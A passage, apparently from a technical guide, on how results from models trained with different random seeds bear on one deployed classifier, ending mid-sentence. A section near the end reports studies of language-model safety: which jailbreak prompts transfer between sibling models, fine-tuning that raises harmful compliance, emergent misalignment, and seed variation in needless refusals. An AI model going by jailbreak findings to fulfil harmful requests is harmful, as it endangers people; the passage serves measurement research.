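Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Across the whole test set, unrelated errors alone would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, and he observed 0.149. He used that small excess to estimate that the standard deviation in true error is 0.033 points.

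The estimator needs every sibling's answer on every image, but many reports give only a mean and a spread. For problems with two classes, there is a shortcut that relies on class-wise calibration, a property Jordan credits Jiang and colleagues with discovering. A training procedure has this property if, for every class and every share $q$, a share $q$ of the inputs that a share $q$ of its models assign to the class belong to it. For example, if the procedure is calibrated, 30% of the images that 30% of its models call "occupied" show an occupied runway.

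Now take the images that a share $q$ of models call occupied. A randomly chosen model is wrong if it answers "occupied" and the runway is clear, with probability $q(1-q)$, or if it answers "clear" and the runway is occupied, with probability $(1-q)q$. The expected error is $2q(1-q)$. On any one of these images, whichever answer is right, the variance of $e_i$ across models is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. Averaged over all images, the noise of the test set therefore contributes a variance of approximately

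$$\frac{\mathrm{err}}{2n}.$$

Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. Its predictions fitted the measured spreads very closely ($R^2=0.996$). With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance.

For the runway siblings in ordinary light, err is 0.008 and $n$ is 10,000. The formula gives a variance of 0.0000004, or a standard deviation of 0.063 points. Subtracting this variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.07^2-0.063^2}$, or about 0.03 points, so roughly four-fifths of the observed variance is noise.

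The familiar binomial formula, $\sqrt{\mathrm{err}(1-\mathrm{err})/n}$, would give 0.089 points of noise, which is more than the siblings' entire observed spread. The formula describes how one model's result would vary over different test sets. The siblings were all tested on the same images, so an image that every model gets wrong adds nothing to the differences between them.

The remainder of 0.03 is fragile, though, because ten runs pin down a standard deviation only loosely. The 95% interval, again under the normal assumption, is

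$$0.07\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{19.02}}=0.048\quad\text{to}\quad 0.07\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{2.70}}=0.128,$$

where 19.02 and 2.70 are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The noise figure of 0.063 falls inside this range, so the between-seed spread may be zero. At the top of the range it would be 0.11 points. If the observed figure stayed at 0.07, the developer would need about 170 runs before the interval excluded zero.

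The correction hardly matters in low sun. For any classifier, the noise variance is at most $\mathrm{err}(1-\mathrm{err})/n$, which here corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.38 points. Subtracting this maximum variance lowers the observed standard deviation only from 1.2 points to 1.14. This conclusion doesn't rely on class-wise calibration, which there is less reason to expect on images unlike the training data.

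A developer who keeps each sibling's answers can also avoid assuming calibration in ordinary light. In a two-class problem, two randomly chosen models disagree about an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. The noise variance is therefore the siblings' average disagreement rate divided by $2n$, whether or not they are calibrated. The developer can also check the calibration assumption by comparing the disagreement rate with the error rate, since the two are equal when class-wise calibration holds.

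### The part of the noise that all siblings share

If the 2,000 low-sun images happen to be easy, all ten siblings will score well, and the spread between their scores won't show why. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of network on simulated maps, isolates this effect by dividing the variance of a score into real differences between seeds, maps that are harder for every model, maps that are harder for particular seeds, and the randomness of a single evaluation. A frozen classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so the last component is zero for the runway siblings, but the effect of images that are hard for every model remains.

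That component adds about 0.27 points of uncertainty to the low-sun mean, if class-wise calibration roughly holds. Including it widens the confidence interval from 2.14%–3.86% to about 2.0%–4.0%. The average clearly meets the limit on these 2,000 images, but only barely meets it for low-sun images in general.

More seeds and more test data reduce different parts of the uncertainty. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and scored each model ten times, using a new random sample of its images each time. The score had a standard deviation of 0.438 between models and 0.137 between samples from the same model. Using ten times as many images per sample would cut the 0.137 to about a third but would not change the 0.438. The paper concludes that only more training seeds reduce the main source of variation, which is right for a claim about the training procedure. The advice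 reverses for a claim about one fielded model, because more test images make the measurement of that model more precise and more siblings do not.

### Exchangeability

The prediction interval assumes that the fielded model and its ten siblings are exchangeable, so that any of the eleven could have been the one fielded. This means the joint probability distribution of their errors is the same whatever order the models are listed in. Drawing the seeds independently and treating the models identically guarantees exchangeability.

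Because the eleven models are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the fielded model does worse than all ten siblings is one in eleven, or 9%. This calculation doesn't assume that results follow a normal curve. The developer needs 19 siblings to bring the chance down to 5%.

The runway developer met the condition by deciding to field the eleventh model before seeing how it performed, but the condition is easy to violate in ordinary development work.

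Discarding failed runs may or may not break exchangeability, depending on the rule. If the developer abandons any run whose training error blows up, and would have abandoned the fielded model for the same reason, the surviving models are still exchangeable, because the rule is in effect part of the training procedure. Dropping siblings because their test results look bad does break exchangeability. With the low-sun spread, leaving out the worst two of twelve siblings would lower the reported mean by about 0.33 points on average and make the spread look smaller.

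A less obvious break happens when the developer tunes the settings on the same seeds that later serve as evidence. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) calls this over-tuning to random seeds. In its demonstration, an automatic tuner adjusted a logic-problem solver using a single problem, so only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. Tuning on one fixed seed quickly produced the best score on that seed, but the performance did not carry over to other seeds. If the runway developer chose its learning rate by comparing results for seeds 1 to 10, an eleventh seed will probably do somewhat worse than the average of those ten. The developer can avoid this by choosing the settings first and then training the siblings with new seeds.

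Changes made to the fielded model after training also set it apart from its siblings. The developer may fine-tune it on newly collected images, compress it by storing the weights with fewer digits, or convert it to a format that the aircraft's computer can run. The sibling results then describe the model as it was before those steps. The developer can restore the comparison by putting the siblings through the same steps before testing them. Compression and conversion usually take little computation compared with training, so there is little reason not to repeat them on the siblings.

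### Picking the best of ten

Suppose the developer had fielded whichever of the ten siblings had the lowest error in ordinary light, instead of training an eleventh model. The lowest of ten values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen model's test-set error would be about $0.80-1.54\times0.07=0.69\%$.

Most of that lead is luck with the test images. The share that is real equals the between-seed variance divided by the observed variance, $0.03^2/0.07^2$, or about 0.18. The winner's expected true error is

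$$0.80-0.18\times(0.80-0.69)\approx0.78\%.$$

If the between-seed spread is actually zero, the fielded model's expected error is 0.80%, and choosing the best-scoring model did nothing to lower it. Either way, reporting 0.69% as the fielded model's error would be too optimistic.

In low sun, the same calculation supports choosing the model with the lowest test error. The best of ten would average about 1.15% error on the test set, and its expected true error is about 1.3%, since at least 90% of the variance reflects real differences between models. The exact figure depends on the normal assumption, but the improvement over the average of 3.0% is far too large for test-set noise to explain.

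### The dispute over choosing a good seed

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao reject the argument that, because verification concerns one model and not the architecture, a developer may simply choose the seed with the best certified result. They say this amounts to tuning a setting after validation, which they call unsound. They also argue that a huge gain from changing only the seed gives little confidence that the model has learned the structure of the problem.

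Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, takes almost the opposite view. He treats the seed as a setting like the learning rate, and recommends trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. He considers this use of seeds safe, but thinks it is risky to fix one arbitrary seed or to vary only the seed when comparing methods. He found at least one of these risky practices in 48 of 85 articles on language processing. He objects to such comparisons because varying only the seed samples a small, biased slice of the models an architecture can produce. This objection doesn't weaken the runway evidence, because the runway claim is about models with exactly these settings.

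The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bethard's developer selects a model on validation data and still has separate test data. The objection about tuning applies when the developer uses the same results to choose a model and to evaluate it. Images not used to choose the model still give a valid test of it, since Dietterich's point about fixed classifiers holds however the developer obtained the model.

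*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of a large language model. For each probe design, the researchers chose the seed with the lowest loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure answers) on validation data, then measured the chosen probe on separate test data. Selecting a seed this way was legitimate but usually achieved little. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed reduced test loss by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction was only 0.003. The difference between the best design and a simple baseline was over 13 times that median reduction.

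Le and Cao's other objection is partly right. A fresh low-sun test can show that the chosen model handles low sun, but not why, and a model that handles it by accident may fail under conditions that nobody tested. But the same is true of a model fielded without selection. Selection lowers the expected error from 3.0% to about 1.3%, so insisting on a random seed would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

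When a developer chooses which sibling to field, the usual prediction interval no longer applies, because it assumes that nobody made such a choice. The test images are also fresh only the first time they are used. Even new images for every attempt don't remove the problem of repeated testing. If ten models each have a true error exactly at the limit, and the test wrongly passes such a model 5% of the time, a developer who tests them one after another until one passes has a 40% chance of success ($1-0.95^{10}$). An assessor therefore needs to know how many models were given the final test, as well as the last one's result.

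### Testing whether one model is typical

The error rate is a coarse check of whether the fielded model is typical of its training procedure, and an assessor may want a finer one. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) proposed one for two-class networks, and *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

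Such a network calculates a score for each class and answers with the higher one. The difference between the scores, the logit gap, indicates how strongly it favours its answer. The later version of the test starts by working out, for each sibling and every value $t$, the share of test images with a gap of at most $t$. This gives one rising curve per sibling, and the average of the curves serves as the reference. The analyst draws the same curve for the candidate model and measures the largest vertical distance between the two. This is the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The candidate passes if the distance is at most

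$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\epsilon}},$$

where $N$ is the number of test images behind each curve and $\epsilon$ the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 5,000 images and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the threshold is 0.033.

With large test sets, this test rejects models over trivial differences, so the analyst may discount a fraction $\alpha$ of the candidate's test images, chosen to bring the curves as close together as possible. The analyst raises $\alpha$ from zero until the candidate passes and repeats this on many resamples of the test set. The candidate's trimming level is the average of the resulting values of $\alpha$. A level near zero means the candidate is typical, and a level of 0.2 means it passes only if the analyst discounts about a fifth of the images.

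In one experiment, small networks learned to tell vehicles from animals. Two of them had accuracies of 91.1% and 91.2% but trimming levels of 0.002 and 0.201. The network with the higher level had less reliable confidence scores. It also disagreed with the combined answer of the other networks on 425 test images, compared with 297 for the typical network. No model with a low trimming level had poor accuracy, but many accurate models had a high trimming level.

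The runway developer can run this check on unlabelled low-sun images, which are easier to collect than labelled ones, because logit gaps don't depend on the correct answers. But the curves pool all the images, so two models can have identical curves and fail on different runways. An untypical model also isn't necessarily unsafe, since the best of ten siblings in low sun may well be untypical.

The 2023 version compares each model with the combined output of all the others, which suits a check on exchangeability. An assessor can use it to calculate a trimming level for the fielded model and each of its ten siblings, then rank them. If the fielded model has the highest level, the assessor has reason to ask what the developer did to it. This is not proof, because an exchangeable model would rank highest one time in eleven.

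Banerjee and colleagues suggest trying at least 30 seeds and choosing a model with high accuracy and a low trimming level. They settled on 30 because, when they averaged the outputs of groups of networks, every group of 30 had a trimming level of 0.05 or less, compared with only 77% of groups of three. A developer who follows this advice is again selecting among seeds, so the chosen model needs to be tested on fresh images.

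### What the run log must record

An assessor cannot tell from ten test results whether the developer trained ten models or forty. Exchangeability depends on how the models were trained and selected, so the evidence for it has to come from records the developer kept at the time.

| Entry in the log | What the assessor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Every run started, with its seed, date and outcome, including crashes | Finding runs that are missing from the report |
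| The rule for abandoning a run, and the date the developer wrote it | Telling a fixed rule from a choice made after seeing results |
| When the developer named the fielded model, and which results existed by then | Deciding whether the siblings are exchangeable with it |
| Which images served for training, tuning, choosing a seed and final testing | Confirming that the final test was fresh |
| How many models took the final test | Allowing for repeated attempts |
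| Each sibling's answer on each test image | Separating between-seed spread from test-set noise |
| Every step after training, for the siblings and the fielded model | Checking that the siblings went through the same steps |

Picard asks researchers to report the minimum and maximum across seeds along with the mean and standard deviation. With ten sibling models, the developer can just as well list all ten results. Fixing the list of seeds in advance also helps. Le and Cao trained their networks with seeds 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, so a missing run would leave a visible gap.

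## Checking which properties sibling models share

Results from ten siblings are a guide to the fielded model only if models from the same training procedure behave alike. How alike they are varies by property, and how alike they need to be depends on how close their results are to the limit. In ordinary light, the runway siblings' mean error is 0.2 points below the limit, a margin nearly seven times the spread between seeds. In low sun, the spread is larger than the margin.

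Those numbers are invented, but researchers have measured the spread of many properties in real networks.

### Average error on familiar data

The strongest evidence that sibling models share an average error rate comes from Jordan, who trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that their true error hardly varied between seeds. The network that did best on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half.

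This happens because the networks' errors on different images are nearly independent. The 10,000 test images form almost 50 million pairs. For all but five of those pairs, the share of networks that classified both images correctly was within 2 percentage points of the share expected if the errors were independent.

Jordan also looked for conditions under which the pattern fails. He repeated the 60,000 runs with shorter training, and he fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

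| Training | Standard deviation of test-set accuracy (points) | Estimated between-seed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection), full training | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After four epochs, nearly all of the observed spread reflects real differences between networks, so a network that looks better than its siblings probably is better. The same is true of BERT-Large, whose accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. BERT-Base had the same data and settings but a tenth of the spread, so an assessor can't assume a procedure is stable just because a similar one was.

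Training can also become less stable with little change in the raw spread of test-set accuracy. When Jordan raised the learning rate of his CIFAR-10 training from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold. A developer who changes such a setting therefore needs to estimate the spread of true accuracy again, even if the spread of test-set accuracy has barely changed.

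In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), with ten seeds per size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size. These were also the only two runs in which the training loss had suddenly spiked, so an assessor who checked the training log would have had a warning.

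*Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about music videos. Three runs with different seeds reached accuracies of 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%, although their final validation losses all lay between 0.198 and 0.207. The least accurate model had the lowest training loss. Most of the difference came from questions that ask for a comparison, on which one model scored about 76% and another 100%. Three runs are too few to estimate how common such a drop is, but they show that similar losses don't guarantee similar accuracy.

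### Stress tests and underspecification

Siblings with the same accuracy on familiar data can still differ when conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) traced this to training procedures that can produce many different models with equally good performance on held-out data from the training source. They called such procedures underspecified. Ordinary testing doesn't distinguish these models, so which one the developer gets depends on the seed.

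They contrasted this with failures built into the data. One published skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so retraining with a new seed would probably reproduce the fault. Differences between siblings can reveal underspecification, but siblings that all learned to look for ink would agree with one another and all be wrong in the clinic.

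The researchers trained several models with different seeds, confirmed that their ordinary accuracy was nearly equal, and gave them stress tests. Some tests compared results across subgroups of the data, others used data from a new source, and others altered an input in a way that should not affect the answer. For a runway classifier, the tests could compare results for concrete and asphalt runways, use images from a new camera, or check that an irrelevant painted marking doesn't change the output.

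One case study used 50 image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Test-set noise can't explain the larger standard deviation, because with 50,000 images it contributes at most 0.18 points. The increase depended on the type of damage. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

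The problem remained in a much larger network with more pre-training. The researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of it from one pre-trained checkpoint (a saved set of weights). They varied the seed, and between groups of ten they also changed how they initialised the new weights. Mean accuracy on ordinary images was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On pixelated images, mean accuracy was 55.5%, far better than ResNet-50's, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On low-contrast images, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice ResNet-50's, so better average robustness doesn't imply closer agreement between siblings.

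Another case study is closer to an approval decision. The team fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was statistically significant in a test that accounted for the sample sizes (p = 0.007). The team also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match actual disease rates. Two of the models had almost identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one.

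Models can also seem to disagree on a subgroup just because it is small. When the researchers tested ten skin-condition classifiers on four skin types, accuracy on two of the types seemed to vary unusually widely between models. They then shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. Chance could explain the variation for one type (p = 0.29) but was a less plausible explanation for the other (p = 0.03). One p-value that low among four comparisons is weak evidence, and the researchers called the analysis exploratory.

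Jordan later measured the true spread under changed conditions, with test-set noise removed. His 1,000 ImageNet networks had a spread of 0.034 points on the main validation set and 0.071 on a newer set collected to resemble it. On three sets that differ in kind from the training data, the spread was 0.179, 0.181 and 0.257 points, with the largest value for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. All these values are much smaller than the 2.4 points for pixelated images. "Shifted data" is too broad a category to have a typical spread, so the spread has to be measured under the condition of interest.

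A sibling's performance under one changed condition is a poor guide to its performance under another. Jordan compared his networks' accuracy on every pair of image sets and found almost no relationship, with $R^2$ below 0.01 for all but one pair. The exception, at 0.14, involved two sets that both contain many sketches. D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between stress tests of language understanding. A sibling that does well in low sun may be no better than average in rain or fog, so the runway developer would need sibling results for each condition separately.

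### Proved robustness

Seeds matter much more for a property that ordinary training does not directly target. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten networks to read handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and ten to recognise frost in satellite images of Mars. They ran a verifier on 100 test images for each network. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that changing any of the pixels by up to a chosen amount cannot alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of images for which the proof succeeded.

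The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points and the frost networks' 0.198 points. These values are small partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set test accuracy (99.4% for digits and 84% for frost). No such rule limited the spread in certified robustness. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other.

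| Images | Largest change allowed per pixel | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

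The differences between digit networks are clearly real. Sampling only 100 images introduces at most 5 points of noise, while the standard deviation across networks is 28.9 points, and a network that did well on one half of the images almost always did well on the other. Jordan's lucky seeds, by contrast, lost nearly all their advantage on new images. An assessor who knew that the average digit network had 54% certified robustness would know very little about any one network.

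However, the size of the spread depends on the allowed change the developer sets. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share proved falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. If the networks differ mainly in the size of change they can tolerate, differences of about 0.001 in that tolerance could produce the whole spread. The networks may therefore be less different than the 28.9-point spread suggests, but some would still pass a requirement set at 0.007 and others would fail it.

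The frost results are harder to interpret. Le and Cao conclude from the weaker correlations that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new data. They may be right, but the test may also have been too small to tell. At a change of 0.0006, sampling 100 images could account for up to 4.9 of the 5.9 points of standard deviation, which would leave little real difference between networks to appear in both halves. The correlation is also very imprecise with ten networks, since a value of 0.311 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8.

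Both sets of results have other limits. The networks had only four layers and the images were 28 pixels square, so the spread could be different in larger systems. The verifier also had only five minutes for each image. Running out of time does not show that a harmful change exists, so some of the spread may come from networks that are hard to analyse rather than fragile. Sibling results cannot replace running the verifier on the deployed model's own weights.

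### Answers to individual inputs

Siblings with the same error rate can make different errors. Suppose two of the runway siblings each get 80 of the 10,000 ordinary images wrong. If class-wise calibration holds, they also disagree on about 80 images. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one sibling is wrong whenever they disagree. Each sibling is therefore wrong alone on about 40 images, and both are wrong on about 40 others.

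| | Sibling B right | Sibling B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sibling A right** | 9,880 images | 40 images |
| **Sibling A wrong** | 40 images | 40 images |

Half of each model's errors are on images that the other model classifies correctly. The assessor can use a sibling to predict accurately how many errors a model makes, but can predict only about half of the images it misclassifies.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry to a research competition, reports two training runs with different seeds that had the same error score, 0.039, but gave different results on 17 test items. Over twelve runs, 92.0% of items were correct every time, 1.8% were never correct, and 6.2% varied. The paper attributes this variation to the seed alone, but the runs also used four different sizes of training set, which may have contributed.

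Sibling models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar data, even when their average accuracy hardly varies. ObjectNet, one of the stress tests in the study by D'Amour and colleagues, shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Their 50 ResNet-50 models looked nearly interchangeable by accuracy on this test, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but two models chosen at random gave different answers on 51% of the images. On ordinary images of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 24.5%.

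Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in medicine in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 models to classify scans, X-rays and blood-cell images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, a statistical test could distinguish only two of 1,000 models from the most accurate model in their group. Yet the share of cases on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one model design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound.

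The 50% figure may include some models that were worse than others, because the test only failed to find differences in accuracy, and measured accuracies in one of the ultrasound groups differed by up to 16 points. The figure also counts a case as disputed if even one of 50 models differs from the rest, so it is much higher than the rate of disagreement between two models would be. The same strict standard makes the blood-cell figure reassuring, since all 50 models agreed on nearly 99% of cases.

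Sibling models can also agree on a wrong answer. Lockfisch and colleagues found cases that every model in a group got wrong, and all twelve runs of the competition entry failed on the same 1.8% of items. Comparing siblings reveals these errors only if someone has labelled the images. The fielded model will probably misclassify any image that all ten runway siblings misclassify. If only five of them get an image wrong, their results predict whether the fielded model will do so no better than a coin toss.

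This matters when a requirement concerns particular inputs. An authority might limit the classifier's average error rate, which counts all images equally, but also require it to recognise an occupied runway in every one of 20 specified scenes. The fielded model may fail some of those scenes even if a sibling passes all 20.

### Safety behaviour of language models

Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers who report results from "different seeds" may therefore have repeated only the post-training of one base model, or repeated both stages, and this choice greatly affects the results.

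Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the two. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. They did three pre-training runs on each of 25 data sets, then gave every base model the same safety training once with each of two seeds. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the team recorded how often it failed to refuse.

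Random sampling of answers makes even two identical models appear to differ a little. The team corrected for this with a standard formula,

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}},$$

where $r$ is the observed correlation between two models' failure rates across the prompts. The reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ indicate how consistently each model's own answers reproduce its failure rates. They are calculated by comparing one half of the answers with the other half.

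Two models from the same base model had an average corrected correlation of 0.984, so they failed on nearly the same prompts. When the models came from separate pre-training runs on the same data, the correlation dropped to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it slightly further, to 0.779. The ordering was the same for all 25 datasets.

Repeating pre-training with the same seed did not restore the match. The team repeated one of the pre-training runs twice from its original seed on different hardware. Models built on the original and the reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that data set than to the 0.985 for models that shared a base. The closely matched models shared one finished set of pre-trained weights.

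The data set clearly mattered more for how often a model failed than for which prompts it failed on. It accounted for 49% of the variance in failure rate, the pre-training run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though the confidence intervals for these shares are wide. The failure rate measured on one model typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its data set.

A list of successful jailbreaks therefore transfers well between versions that share a base model and less well to a newly pre-trained one. Of the prompts that jailbroke one model in at least 90% of attempts, 75% did the same to a model with the same base, and 61% did the same to a model from another pre-training run on the same data.

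The study's largest models are tiny by current standards, although the pattern also appeared at two smaller sizes. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, while a check against human labels suggested 28%. This casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison, because human labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement between those with a shared base.

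Studies of fine-tuning suggest that siblings share the direction of a change in safety more reliably than its size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on two harmless collections of instructions, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, it was 73% with one seed and 82% with another after otherwise identical training. Some of that gap probably came from random sampling of the answers.

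Reporting only whether each seed produced a significant effect makes seeds look less consistent than they are. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, and compared the results. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds and three with only one, but in all three the other seed also moved the score in the harmful direction. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference between insecure-code and secure-code training on a ten-point scale was 2.06 with one seed and 0.99 with the other, and only the larger difference was significant.

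Even among safety measures, some vary more between seeds than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of safety-training an 8-billion-parameter model. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, while the rate of refusals of harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. The difference in unsafe answers may be small partly because such answers were rare, and two seeds give only a rough idea of the spread. Still, a developer who finds that the rate of unsafe answers is stable across seeds can't assume that the rate of needless refusals is stable too.

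Before attributing any of these differences to training, the assessor has to rule out random sampling of the answers as the cause. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) also varied "random seeds", but these controlled how four already trained models sampled their answers to 876 harmful prompts. Its results show how consistently a single set of weights behaves and give no information about sibling models.

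*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured how much of the apparent difference between models can come from measurement noise. It labelled training problems by difficulty, based on how often a model solved them in 32 attempts. Models trained with different seeds disagreed on 24.9% of the labelled set, by a measure of overlap between lists. Testing one fixed model twice gave 20.2%, about four-fifths as much. With 128 attempts per problem, the figures fell to 16.6% and 12.3%. A developer comparing language-model siblings should therefore test at least one of them twice and use the disagreement between those tests as the baseline for judging disagreement between models.

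### What an assessor may infer from each property

The measurements support different inferences about a fielded model. All of them assume that it is exchangeable with its siblings.

| Property | Typical agreement among siblings | What may be inferred about the fielded model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on familiar data, after stable training | Very close: a true spread of about 0.03 points for Jordan's image classifiers | Its error rate is probably close to the siblings' mean |
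| Average error after short or unstable training | Variable: a spread of 0.5 points after four epochs and 2.1 for BERT-Large | A range, which is useful only if the limit lies well outside it |
| Average error under changed conditions | Depends on the condition: from 0.2 points to more than 2 | A range for that condition only, and nothing about other conditions |
| Proved robustness | Poor where measured: standard deviations of 5 to 29 points in Le and Cao's small networks | Very little about its own certified share |
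| Answers to individual inputs | Partial: two-class siblings share about half their errors if class-wise calibration holds | Probable failure where all siblings fail, but no firm prediction where they disagree |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, with a shared base model | Very close: a correlation of 0.98 | Most prompts that often defeat a sibling will often defeat it too |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, with separate pre-training | Moderate to close: a correlation of 0.81 | Prompts that defeat a sibling are worth trying, but others may work better |
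| Change in safety after fine-tuning | Usually the same direction, by different amounts | The likely direction of the change, but not its size |

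## Testing the fielded model and combining the result with sibling evidence

Testing the fielded model on fresh images estimates that model's error rate, while sibling results give at best a range for it. As Dietterich noted of any fixed classifier, the calculation depends only on how the tester picked the images, not on how the developer made the model.

### Exact bounds from fresh images

Suppose the tester draws $n$ images independently from the source. A frozen model with true error $p$ gets each one wrong with probability $p$, so its number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from $n$ tosses of a biased coin. If the model makes $x$ errors, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value $p_U$ that solves

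$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

A model with a true error rate above $p_U$ would have less than a 5% chance of making so few errors. The bound does not assume a normal distribution.

In ordinary light, the fielded model made 82 errors in 10,000 images. The upper bound on its error rate is 0.98%, so the model meets the 1% requirement with 95% confidence. It could have made at most 83 errors and still passed. A model with a true error rate of 0.80%, the siblings' average, would fail a test of this size about a third of the time, even though it meets the requirement. With 20,000 images, it would fail about one time in ten.

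In low sun, the fielded model made 90 errors in 2,000 (4.5%), with a two-sided 95% interval of 3.6% to 5.5%. The interval includes the 4% limit, so the test doesn't prove that the model breaks the requirement. A model exactly at the limit would make 90 or more errors 14% of the time. But the developer has to show that the model meets the requirement, which would have taken 65 errors or fewer.

These bounds are only as good as the sample of images. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. The images must also be independent. If the 2,000 low-sun images were ten nearly identical video frames from each of 200 landings, the test would have closer to 200 independent cases. Nine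 errors in 200 give the same 4.5% error rate but a wider interval, 2.1% to 8.4%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic.

The developer should also fix the number of images before the test. Adding images until the bound falls below the limit gives a model several chances to pass, much like testing one model after another until one succeeds.

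### Why tests on siblings can't be pooled

Some requirements are so strict that a model has to pass the test without any errors. With $x=0$, the equation above reduces to $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$, so $p_U$ is roughly $3/n$. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 cases without an error.

A developer might try to reach that total by running 3,000 cases on each of ten siblings. If the ten models have true errors $e_1,\dots,e_{10}$ with average $\bar e$, and every model gets its own fresh cases, the probability of seeing no failures is

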